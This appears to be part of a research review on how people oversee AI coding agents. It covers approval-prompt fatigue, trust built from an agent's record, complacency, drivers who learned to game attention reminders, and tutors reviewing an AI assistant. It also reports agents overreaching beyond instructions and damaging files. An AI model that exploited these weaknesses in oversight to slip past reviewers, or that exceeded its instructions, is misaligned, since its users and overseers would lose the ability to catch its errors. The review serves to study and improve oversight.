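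Breaks also helped. In Vance and colleagues' statistical model, a break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds that a student would reject a risky app, an effect about as large as the decline from 29 additional warnings, or six days' worth. A developer who returns to a coding agent on Monday may read the first few prompts more carefully than Friday's last ones. But the students' rejection rate still fell over the three weeks, even with nights and weekends off.

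### Whether varied or fewer prompts restore attention

Varying the appearance of prompts slows habituation, at least over three weeks and at a handful of warnings a day. It may do less for a developer who gets a hundred prompts a day and would soon have seen every variation. It also can't fix learned dismissal. If only one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, putting a red background on all of them doesn't help the developer tell which one it is.

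Cutting useless prompts should help with both problems, but there is little direct evidence that it restores attention. Ancker and colleagues base their recommendation for fewer repeated alerts on correlations, and cite a study in which pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after a hospital removed irrelevant alerts. The rate could have fallen that much without any change in attention. If pharmacists had overridden 93 of every 100 alerts, and the hospital removed 50 that they always overrode, they would override 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%.

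The simulated assistant study offers a more direct test, and seeing fewer prompts did not help people block more overreaches. Participants who had to approve all 18 actions blocked 59.6% of the seven that went beyond their instructions. For a second group, software approved eight safe actions and asked about the other ten, so 70% of the prompts concerned a real overreach, yet participants blocked only 53.9% of the overreaches. A third group set standing rules first and got about 11 prompts each. They approved 67% of the overreaches they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that saw every prompt. However, the session lasted around 11 minutes, probably too short for people to grow tired of 18 prompts or learn that a smaller set deserves more trust.

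Over a longer period, the case for fewer prompts rests mainly on modelling. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited and finds that asking about more actions can make an agent less safe. The rates from Anthropic's experiment can illustrate how. Suppose that a session has 200 actions, including two dangerous ones that are equally likely to come at any point. The user catches 17% of dangerous actions in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that. If the agent asks about every action, the user catches 8% of the dangerous ones on average. If the agent asks only about the 40 actions that a filter rates riskiest, and these include 90% of the dangerous ones on average, the user catches 17% of those, or about 15% of all dangerous actions. The catch rate nearly doubles only if the number of prompts causes the decline, and even then the user misses most of the dangerous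 actions.

More informative prompts would raise the catch rate more, but they take longer to read. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the version with a summary of the consequences took a median of 33 seconds, about twice as long as the conventional prompt, and participants found it more demanding. At that rate, a developer who got 100 such prompts a day would spend 55 minutes on them. Unless the number of prompts fell sharply, people would have a strong incentive to stop reading these too.

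People might also turn approval requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had enabled a mode that allowed everything, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the user had approved a prompt that didn't show what the command would do to the files. These reports cover only accidents, so they don't show how risky either habit is. But they suggest that reducing the number of prompts could keep some users from disabling them altogether. Experiments can't detect this benefit if participants can't turn the prompts off.

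## How people learn to trust an agent from its record

People may also check less because the agent's work keeps turning out well. A developer whose agent has finished 50 jobs without a visible mistake has some evidence that the next job will be fine. Whether that justifies skipping a check depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how likely the developer was to notice any earlier mistakes.

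### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as merging an agent's code without reading it. Trust affects reliance, but so do workload, time pressure and people's confidence in their own ability. A developer with a release due in an hour may merge code from an agent they distrust. Developers may also run tests out of habit, even when they trust the agent. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) suggests that checking may be a similar habit in everyday chatbot use, largely separate from trust.

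Trust and reliance can also change separately in experiments. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that showed which claims in an AI system's answers had supporting evidence. People trusted the system less when they used the interface, but their reliance on its answers did not change significantly. The study had only 26 participants, who were short of time, so it could have missed a modest change.

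Trust calibration is how closely trust matches what the system can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's abilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They also ask how specific trust is. Suppose an agent gets 99% of page layouts right but only 80% of refund calculations, and four jobs in five are layouts. A developer who considers it 95% reliable is right on average, but will check the layouts too much and the refunds too little.

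### A simple rule for when to check

A developer who has no idea how often a new agent fails might treat every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After *n* clean runs, the developer would weight each possible failure rate *p* by (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the chance that an agent with that rate would have such a record. The weighted average of the rates is 1/(*n* + 2), so the expected chance of failure is one in two before the first run, one in 12 after ten clean runs and one in 102 after 100.

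Now suppose that a check costs *c* minutes and catches a fraction *d* of failures, each of which would cost *L* minutes. The next check saves *dL*/(*n* + 2) minutes on average, so it pays as long as that exceeds *c*. If a check takes five minutes and catches half of the failures, the results are:

| Cost of a failure | Roughly equivalent to | Clean runs after which checking stops paying |
|---|---|---|
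| 50 minutes | An hour's work | 3 |
| 500 minutes | A day's work | 48 |
| 5,000 minutes | Two weeks' work | 498 |
| 50,000 minutes | Five months' work | 4,998 |

By this rule, a developer could sensibly stop reading layout changes within days but keep reading changes to the refund code for years. Many people say they vary their checks. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verified what a language model told them, 51% said they did so selectively, and 11% said they never did. Participants cited the stakes among their reasons.

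The rule somewhat undervalues checks because it counts only the failure a check might catch now. A check can also reveal that the agent is worse than the developer thought, which would change how they treat later jobs. Someone who plans to use the agent for months should therefore keep checking longer than the table suggests.

A uniform prior is also unusually wary. People usually begin with some impression of how good a system is, often from its maker. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) models perceived reliability as a weighted average of what people hear about a system and what they see it do. Suppose the maker puts the error rate at 1%, and a developer gives that figure as much weight as 50 observed results. In the 500-minute example, checking is worthwhile only when the failure rate is above 2%, so this developer would never start checking. Five errors in the next 50 results would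 raise their estimate to 5.5%, but only if the developer found out about them.

### What a clean record leaves out

The rule counts every run that looked clean as a success, although the check misses half of all failures. A developer who allowed for the missed failures would estimate the failure rate after 48 clean checks at about 4%, not 2%, and would keep checking until about the 98th clean check.

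People often judge whether an agent has succeeded by signs that faulty work can also show. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reviews studies in which users took fluent writing or the presence of citations as evidence of accuracy. In the earlier interviews, experienced developers relied on passing tests and a sensible plan in the same way.

One remedy is to give unchecked work less weight. *PA-User* (2026), a model of a simulated user, does this because someone who accepts an item without verifying it notices only obvious failures. If an unchecked job counts for a tenth of a checked one, 20 checked jobs and 80 unchecked ones count as 28 clean runs, and the expected failure rate is one in 30. Counting all 100 as successes gives one in 102. In the 500-minute example, a developer using the first estimate would keep checking, and one using the second would stop. Even a tenth is too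 much weight for silent defects, because they can't be seen without checking the job.

People who stop checking an agent's work also stop learning how reliable it is. Suppose the agent fails on 4% of jobs, each check has a 2% chance of finding a fault, and a check takes five minutes but saves ten on average. Then 38% of developers would get 48 clean results in a row and stop checking. Stopping would be a mistake, and they would do no later checks that could correct it. Excessive trust therefore persists, while excessive caution tends to wear off because developers who happen to find a fault early keep checking and gather more evidence.

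Lee and See describe a similar loop, in which people monitor highly trusted automation less and their trust may keep growing despite occasional faults. The bias reverses when people are deciding whether to use a system at all, because those who distrust it leave it switched off and never see it work.

A change of task or model can make an accurate record misleading. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people worked with a simulated AI system on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, with accuracy that differed between tasks. People who rated its accuracy ten points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate three to four points higher. Some carry-over may be reasonable when the same system does both jobs, but skill at grammar is weak evidence that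 an itinerary will work.

Within each task, people's beliefs moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating probabilities) would require. Because they update slowly, people take longer to relax their checks, and they would also take longer to react to a new version that performed worse.

According to Lee and See, older research on industrial controls found that a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. People may find it harder to judge a general-purpose agent separately on each kind of task, because it does every job through the same interface.

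New models also limit how much evidence anyone can collect. At five jobs a day, 5,000 clean runs would take nearly three years, and the developer would probably have changed models several times by then.

Developers may also stop checking too soon because they haven't seen a rare disaster. Suppose one job in 10,000 destroys the shop's order history, a loss of 500,000 minutes. The average loss is then 50 minutes per job, so a five-minute check that catches half of these disasters saves an average of 25 minutes. But about 90% of developers would see no such disaster in their first 1,000 jobs. If they estimated the loss from a failure based on the small mistakes they had seen, they might stop checking after 48 jobs.

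A near miss on a British railway shows how an uneventful record can mislead. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on how accident investigations use the term, recounts how a team near Doncaster walked back from a job in May 2015 while trains were still running. Nothing happened, so they assumed they could do the same after lunch.

### Experiments on trust over repeated use

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent test of whether people learn from an AI system's record. In the first three of its four experiments, students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for. Over the first four conversations it was always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth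 it always disagreed with the student. Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others got no feedback.

The table shows how often students adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation:

| Adviser's record | Unsure students, with feedback | Unsure students, no feedback | Confident students, with feedback | Confident students, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
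| Always right | 95% | 90% | 67% | 38% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% | 21% | 48% |

The "unsure" columns come from two experiments, with 123 and 128 students, who discussed a question they were unsure about. The "confident" columns come from a third experiment, with 420 students, which assigned feedback at random. Its last question was one the student had answered correctly and felt sure about, so anyone who followed the adviser switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

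With feedback, students learned to rely less on the bad adviser, though it still persuaded many of them. Without feedback, an adviser's record made no reliable difference to how much students relied on it, and the apparent advantage for the bad adviser among confident students could be due to chance. Students had some sense that the bad adviser was less accurate. In the second experiment, they rated how often each adviser was wrong on a seven-point scale, giving the good adviser 3.0 and the bad one 4.0. Yet they followed both about equally often, so here too their behaviour did not match their attitude.

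Jones and colleagues found that people relied heavily on the adviser from the start, though the researchers had expected them to begin wary and trust it more as it proved itself. Reliance fell mainly when feedback exposed errors. People therefore behaved more like someone who already believed the system was good than like the developer with a uniform prior.

These conversations lasted about a minute each, and the adviser was trying to persuade, which a coding agent normally isn't. Developers also get some feedback from their work. A crash or a failed test works like the feedback in the experiment, but a silent defect leaves them like the students who never learned the answers. They might therefore calibrate their trust well for visible faults but badly for silent ones.

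*Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (Shah, Porter and colleagues, 2025), a longer study, found that students' average trust in GitHub Copilot rose as they used it. The researchers surveyed 71 computer science students before and after a class on Copilot, and again after a ten-day project in which the students used it to add a feature to a large program. About half had never used Copilot before. Students who trusted it more mentioned seeing it produce correct code, while those who trusted it less mostly cited wrong suggestions.

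Even with higher trust, the students stressed after the project that Copilot needed a competent programmer to verify or correct its work. Shah and colleagues measured attitudes and chose not to treat accepting suggestions as a sign of trust, so the study doesn't show whether students checked less. The instructor also demonstrated Copilot in class, which may account for some of the early increase in trust.

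The clearest measurements of how trust falls and recovers after a failure come from studies of robots. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) had people work on two construction tasks with a robot that first succeeded and then failed in each. In the first task, the average trust score dropped from 76.5 after the success to 57.0 after the failure. The robot then apologised with a sad face, and the score rose to 65.6, recovering 44% of the loss. In the second task, the score fell from 74.2 to 54.1, and an apology recovered 38% of the loss.

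In *When Robots Say No* (2025), participants' trust also fell sharply after a robot broke it. By the end of the experiment, those who had heard an explanation rated their trust at 7.89 on average, nearly its level before the drop, while those who had heard none rated it at 6.21.

An apology doesn't make the next failure less likely, so people who trust an agent again because it apologized do so without new evidence that it is reliable. An explanation can be a better reason to trust it again if the explanation is true and lets people predict when the problem will happen. Lee and See report that people can come to trust a faulty system once they know how to work around the fault, and that a small unpredictable fault damaged trust more than a large constant one.

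They also describe how trust usually recovers after a fault. If *T*₀ is trust just after the fault and *T*₁ is the level to which it is returning, trust after time *t* is roughly *T*₁ − (*T*₁ − *T*₀)*e*^(−*t*/*τ*), where a larger *τ* means a slower recovery. Recovery is fastest at first and about 63% complete when *t* equals *τ*. A time-series model of this type accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in how much operators relied on automation. Trust held up better when a system's reliability declined from a good start than when it improved from a bad one, so a good first month with an agent could make people slow to notice a later decline.

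Trust scores don't show how long people keep checking more carefully after a visible failure. In Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment, the effect on later checking was short-lived.

### When checking less is reasonable

In 2000 the automation researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to how their field used the word "complacency". Researchers would call operators complacent because they had missed a fault. But even someone who divides their attention in the best possible way will miss some faults, because nobody can watch everything at once. To show that an operator was complacent, researchers therefore need to compare how often the operator looked with how often they should have looked. Moray and Inagaki added, in a passage that Aerossurance quotes, that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

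The checking rule shows why their view was reasonable. If an agent fails on 1% of jobs and each failure wastes 500 minutes, a five-minute check that catches half of the failures saves only two and a half minutes on average. Over 1,000 jobs, a developer who never checked would let ten failures through and lose 5,000 minutes. Checking every job would take 5,000 minutes, and the five failures it missed would waste another 2,500, for a total of 7,500. An investigator who looked at any one of the ten failures might call the developer careless, although not checking was the better policy.

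Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, extends this reasoning to how long people should check. In his model, a defect takes five minutes to find on average, ten to repair, and 600 to deal with if it gets through. Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as the chance that an undetected defect remains is above 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%. If a share *q* of drafts is defective, the best checking time is 5 × ln(*q*/0.85%) minutes, or zero if *q* is already below the threshold:

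| Drafts with a defect | Best checking time | Catch rate | Defects that get through, per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 5 |

Until the error rate drops below the threshold, a better agent saves the reviewer time without reducing the number of defects that get through. As the agent improves, the reviewer's catch rate falls from 92% to zero, even though the reviewer makes the right choice every time. A falling catch rate is therefore not enough to show that experience has made people complacent, unless the defects are serious. If each missed defect wasted 60,000 minutes, the same reviewer should spend about 20 minutes on each draft even at an error rate of 0.5%, and would catch 98% of the defects.

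Researchers have compared people's monitoring with an optimal standard and found mixed results. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculated the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation and applied the result to earlier data. People with constantly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than they could have, but became more efficient over time. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that monitoring suffers when other tasks compete for attention, so people can miss faults even when their trust is well placed.

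The amount of checking that is rational for a worker may also be wrong for the employer. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who choose how much to delegate and check according to what they themselves gain and lose. Suppose a wrong refund takes the developer 50 minutes to fix but creates 5,000 minutes of complaints and corrections for the shop. By the earlier rule, the developer would stop checking after three clean runs, while the shop would want 498. This can happen even if the developer is neither lazy nor mistaken about the agent. Huang and colleagues also find that two workers with nearly equal skill at checking can choose very different amounts of oversight.

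### The evidence users would need

People rarely know even roughly how often an agent fails, how many failures their checks catch or how much harm a missed failure does, yet the argument for checking less assumes that they do. Lijo calculates that it would take 352 drafts of the same kind, all thoroughly checked and free of errors, to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.85%. With a uniform prior, the average estimate falls below 0.85% after only 116 such drafts. This is a weaker standard of proof, and someone who stops at 116 accepts a considerable chance that the true error rate is higher than 0.85%.

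Trusting an agent too much can waste more time than trusting it too little. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who believes errors are ten times rarer than they are can lose about 33 minutes per draft once the extra defects are counted, even though each draft appears to take 12 minutes less. A reviewer who believes errors are ten times more common than they are loses only seven minutes. This gives people a reason to be cautious when they have little evidence, but a reviewer who trusts the agent too much sees the saved time immediately and may never learn of the defects.

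Information from outside a user's own experience with an agent may not fix this. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) warns that optimistic claims from benchmark results can lead people to trust an agent too much and stop verifying its work. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions also made people more confident with no meaningful effect on their accuracy, though it helped them find errors faster.

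*When Should Users Check?* argues that as agents improve, checks become less useful for catching frequent errors and more useful for keeping trust calibrated. To keep trust calibrated, a check has to be able to expose faults. If someone opens the refund code and sees only that it looks tidy, they add another clean result to the agent's record even if the totals are wrong. Comparing a sample of statements with the shop's payment records would show whether the agent deserved that clean result.

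## How monitoring of reliable automation declines over weeks and months

A developer can keep checking an agent's work and still miss its faults, because people find it hard to watch for something that rarely happens. Researchers in aviation and industrial control studied this problem long before coding agents existed. They call it complacency when someone checks an automated system less than its risk of failure warrants. Most of their experiments last no more than a few hours, so they help explain why monitoring fails but can't show how it changes over months. A few field studies have followed the same people for longer, including drivers over four weeks and university tutors over three months.

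### Why people miss rare failures

Attention tends to slip the longer someone watches for a signal. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement and have found it in people who monitor semi-automated trains and industrial processes or watch computer networks for intrusions. It develops within a single stint of work, so on its own it can't explain why someone just back from a weekend off would monitor less in their fourth week than in their first.

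People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, which *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) recounts, people missed 7% of targets when half of the searches contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In 1,000 searches, that is 35 misses out of 500 targets in the first case and 3 out of 10 in the second, so making targets 50 times rarer cut the number of misses only about twelvefold. If code reviewers behave the same way, an agent that makes 50 times fewer mistakes is still a big improvement, but a smaller one than its error rate suggests.

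One explanation is that people want more evidence before they report something rare. Suppose searchers catch 93% of common targets and raise false alarms on 7% of searches without a target, which gives a sensitivity (*d′*) of about 2.95. If they become more reluctant to report a target when targets are rare, but can still distinguish targets from non-targets as well as before, their catch rate could fall to 70% while their false alarm rate falls to about 0.8%.

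Monitoring may also decline because people's minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering.

The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including having two people search together and forcing people to respond more slowly. The only one that helped was inserting short bursts of searches in which targets were common and people got feedback. False alarms also rose, which suggests that the bursts worked partly by making people more willing to report a target.

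Trained radiologists and American airport screeners also miss more targets when targets are rare, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026). *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* found the same effect for serious dangers in traffic.

### When other tasks compete for attention

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people operated a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel, while software monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunction that the software missed.

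In one experiment, people monitored software that detected malfunctions. For some people, the share of malfunctions it detected stayed constant, at either a high or a low level. For others, it alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant software were substantially worse at catching its failures than people with the variable software. Because this group included people whose software was always poor, consistent performance may make people less watchful even when it is bad.

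People whose only task was monitoring caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the software's reliability varied. Boredom is therefore an unlikely cause of the complacency, because monitoring alone is surely duller than monitoring while flying. People with several tasks probably gave their attention to the ones that weren't automated. A developer who only watches a single agent is in roughly the same position as the people who only monitored, while one who also writes emails or runs nine other agents is closer to those who became complacent.

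*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found complacency in both novices and experts and concluded that simple practice can't overcome it. The review reached a similar conclusion about automation bias, in which people follow a decision aid's wrong advice or overlook a problem the aid didn't flag. This bias affects novices and experts, individuals and teams, and neither training nor instructions prevent it. Experts may still catch more faults than novices.

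### What people learn from a failure

Training that includes automation failures can reduce complacency. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey studied 24 people who ran a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Experiencing the aid's failures in training made people check its advice more thoroughly later, but didn't eliminate the risk of complacency.

*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) then tested whether a long run of successes would undo such a lesson. In the study, 88 engineering students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When a fault set off the alarm, an aid proposed a diagnosis, which the student could check against the system's readings before accepting it. The researchers had warned all the students that the aid could be wrong and told them to check every time. The aid gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses,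 then a final wrong one. Half of the students had also seen it give a wrong diagnosis at the start.

| Students who followed the wrong advice at the end | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

A single early failure cut the error rate from about 20% to 4.5%. The longer run of correct diagnoses made no significant difference. Among students who worked through all 20 diagnoses, checking stayed roughly level over the two hours. Those who had seen an early failure looked at 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for the others. This counts against the idea that every success makes people check a little less, at least over two hours and among people who have recently been told to check.

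Of the 11 students who followed the wrong advice, six had skipped some of the readings and five had opened every reading they needed. Four of those five seem to have looked at the readings without properly taking them in, and the fifth apparently noticed the contradiction but discounted it. Judging code reviewers by a log of the files they opened would therefore mean mistaking some inattentive reviewers for careful ones.

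People can also draw a narrow lesson from a failure. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey exposed trainees to cases where an aid failed to raise an alarm. The trainees then relied less on the alarms and overlooked fewer faults, but they did not check the aid's diagnoses more carefully and followed wrong ones just as often. By analogy, a developer whose agent once deleted the wrong file might watch for deletions but keep trusting its refund calculations.

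### Drivers in their first month with partial automation

Partial driving automation controls a car's speed and steering, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American non-profit, has worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study how drivers' behaviour changes as they get used to the automation.

In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) lent ten volunteers a Volvo S90 for four weeks. They could drive manually, use adaptive cruise control (which manages speed and the distance to the car ahead) or use Pilot Assist, which also steers. The researchers counted drivers as disengaged if they were handling a phone or other electronics, or had both hands off the wheel.

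At first, drivers' disengagement differed little or not at all between manual driving, adaptive cruise control alone and Pilot Assist, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. After a month, drivers using Pilot Assist were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the beginning. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually, as Reagan says in The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Study Underlines the Perils of Driver Disengagement* (2020). With adaptive cruise control alone, disengagement was no higher than in manual driving.

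In *Rinse and repeat* (2024), Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues reanalysed these ten drivers and added 19 others. This time they also counted activities such as eating and grooming. The table shows the share of highway driving time that people spent on tasks needing both eyes and hands:

| Drivers | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours of Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
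|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ten | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| Ten who drove after one software update | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| Nine regular highway drivers, after two updates | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

The 20 drivers in the first two groups initially did fewer of these tasks with Pilot Assist than without it, perhaps because they were watching an unfamiliar system. By the second half of the month, they did more, so their attention to the road got worse. In the original group, the increase was not statistically significant on this combined measure, but time with both hands off the wheel rose significantly, from 0.5% to 6.2%.

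The regular highway drivers were distracted for about a third of the time they drove with Pilot Assist from the start, and this didn't change significantly. Reagan and colleagues suggest in the study's journal version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (2025), that people who drive a lot on roads where the system works well may adapt to it sooner. They had also emphasised the system's benefits when training this group, but had told the earlier groups more about its limits.

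The increases in the first two groups are based on very little driving. The 24.7% figure represents about nine minutes of distraction across ten people, so a single long distraction by one driver could have changed it noticeably. Selection may also have contributed to the increases, even though the study followed the same people throughout. Reagan and colleagues think that some cautious drivers tried Pilot Assist and then stopped using it, so most of the later data would have come from more trusting drivers.

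The study also didn't measure how many hazards drivers missed, so it shows that their attention declined but not that they caught fewer hazards. Eating a sandwich while the car steers may be safer than eating one while driving manually, but Reagan and colleagues point out that nobody has demonstrated this.

### Drivers who learned the timing of reminders

Carmakers try to keep drivers attentive with reminders. Autopilot in the 2020 Tesla Model 3 treated small turning forces on the steering wheel as a sign that the driver was attentive. If it detected none for a while, it displayed a message and a flashing light. If the driver didn't respond, it added sounds, and eventually it slowed the car and disabled automated steering for the rest of the trip.

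Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, studied 14 people who had never used partial automation before. Over a month, they drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders. The study's statistical model gives these estimates:

| Reminders per 1,000 miles with Autopilot on | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders that ended at the first stage | 262 | 331 |
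| Average length | 3.5 seconds | 3.1 seconds |
| Reminders that escalated | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Average length | 15.6 seconds | 16.3 seconds |

First-stage reminders rose by 26%, while escalated ones fell by 64%. Multiplying the rates by the average lengths gives about 16 minutes of reminders per 1,000 miles in the first week and 17 in the fourth. Reminders became more frequent but shorter, so the total time barely changed.

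Around the first-stage reminders, the share of time drivers spent with both hands off the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in the fourth week than in the first, and the share they spent looking away from the road was nine points higher. They took about 2.8 seconds to put a hand back on the wheel in both weeks, but in the fourth week they took their hands off again about a second sooner after a reminder ended.

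The drivers got better at satisfying the system. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the last, although one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts overall. Shorter lapses may also be safer, since crash risk rises the longer a driver looks away. But IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) points out that lapses can become so frequent that the attentive moments between them are of little use. The study can't show which effect was larger, because it didn't measure crashes or missed hazards. It also examined behaviour only during the reminders and in the ten seconds before and after them.

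About half of the reminders came when the driver already had a hand on the wheel, so the system was using steering force as a sign of attention. IIHS president David Harkey said that if you train people to think that paying attention means nudging the wheel, "then that's exactly what they'll do." Similarly, if a company required reviewers to write a comment on every change an agent made, they might learn to write comments quickly without reading the code more closely.

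### Eight tutors over three months

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) is the closest of these field studies to the oversight of agents. Its participants were eight tutors on a university statistics course, who reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 students alongside their usual teaching and grading. Each tutor had to give written feedback on at least five conversations a week.

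Students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant that term. The minimum of about 480 reviews in 12 weeks would have covered 19% of them, if each was a separate conversation and no two tutors chose the same one. The tutors had to choose which conversations to review, like the engineers whose agents write more than they can read.

The tutors could largely decide how and when to do the reviews, and they found the workload manageable. They complained mainly that the conversations were repetitive and that they couldn't tell whether their feedback changed anything. They mentioned the task less and less in their weekly meetings, and one eventually did not want "to read it anymore".

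Between the fifth and ninth weeks, only one of the eight tutors gained a sense of mastery, and for some it fell, although people are usually expected to gain it with practice. In the ninth week, the researchers added features such as a filter for choosing conversations and a page for sharing them with other tutors. They also used the tutors' feedback to revise the assistant's instructions, for the first and only time. The sense of mastery then rose for seven of the eight, but in the final workshop tutors were still unsure how much their feedback mattered.

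Many of the tutors liked the filter because it let them concentrate on the most stimulating conversations. That may have helped them stay engaged, but those conversations don't necessarily contain the most harmful mistakes. Tutors could more easily skip a dull exchange in which the assistant confidently teaches the wrong formula.

It is unclear whether the tutors' oversight got worse. Faas and colleagues asked how the work felt and did not count the errors that tutors caught. Errors would have been hard to count because nobody had settled what the assistant should do. One tutor noticed that they had seen something as a problem in one chat and "as the opposite" in another. The tutors' motivation seems to have fallen, and they changed how they worked during the last three weeks, but the study doesn't show whether the new approach was effective.

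### How far this applies to agents

The time-on-task decline should matter less for reviewing finished work than for driving, provided that reviewers take breaks when their attention slips. A driver has to notice a hazard in time to brake, while a developer can usually put off reviewing an agent's finished code, read it twice and run it. The decline matters more when a developer has turned off permission prompts and relies on interrupting the agent, especially during a long turn in which it could do something irreversible.

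Being able to pause helps much less with rare faults. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts older vigilance research, which used signals that appeared briefly and vanished, with medical image screening, where people can look at each image for as long as they like. Rare targets are still hard to catch in this work, and only three or four women in every 1,000 screened for breast cancer have it. Like a small tumour, a silent defect in an agent's code stays where it is, and the person who missed it may not find out for months.

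But code reviewers don't have to find every fault by reading. Tests can find some faults and aren't subject to fatigue, though the faults that remain are rarer and harder to spot. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 changes are faulty and that reviewers working alone catch 70% of the faults, so they miss six. If tests catch 18 of the 20, only two faulty changes reach the reviewers. Even if the reviewers' catch rate then falls to 50% because faults have become rare, only one gets through instead of six.

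The spacecraft experiment is closer to supervising an agent than the driving studies are, because the aid proposed an answer and waited for the student's approval. About one in five students who hadn't seen the aid fail followed its wrong advice, even though they could check every reading before accepting the diagnosis. However, the students were dealing with a failing oxygen supply against the clock while doing two other tasks, and few code reviews are that urgent.

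Faas and colleagues observe that live monitoring is hard because so little happens, while reviewing many interactions later is more eventful but repetitive. Attention can drift in either case. A developer who opens the tenth similar change of the afternoon has plenty of time to read it, but may have as little interest in it as the tutors had in another statistics chat.

Undoing an agent's work limits the harm from a missed fault only if somebody notices the fault in time. A developer can restore the earlier refund code in seconds, but customers may already have received the wrong statements. The driving studies are most relevant to actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending those statements or deleting the shop's records, because the overseer has to notice the problem before the action takes effect.

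## Whether practice with agents or knowledge of the work helps people catch errors

People can give an agent's work their full attention and still miss an error because they don't know what correct work looks like. Knowledge of the work might therefore make up for some of the decline in monitoring. Practice with agents might help too, if it teaches people where agents tend to go wrong. Dissanayake and colleagues measured both in their coding experiment.

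### Python skill and practice with agents

The 36 participants used a coding agent to write short Python functions that a gym might need, such as one that totals members' charges. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Before they could finish, the code had to pass automatic checks, and the researchers had told them that these covered only basic functionality. Each person had two tasks in which the agent's code was correct, two in which it failed the checks, and two in which it passed despite a silent defect. In the billing task, for example, the defective code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from the member's total.

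People who rated themselves as better Python programmers fixed more of the silent defects:

| Self-rated Python skill | People | Silent defects fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 16.7% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39.1% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57.1% |

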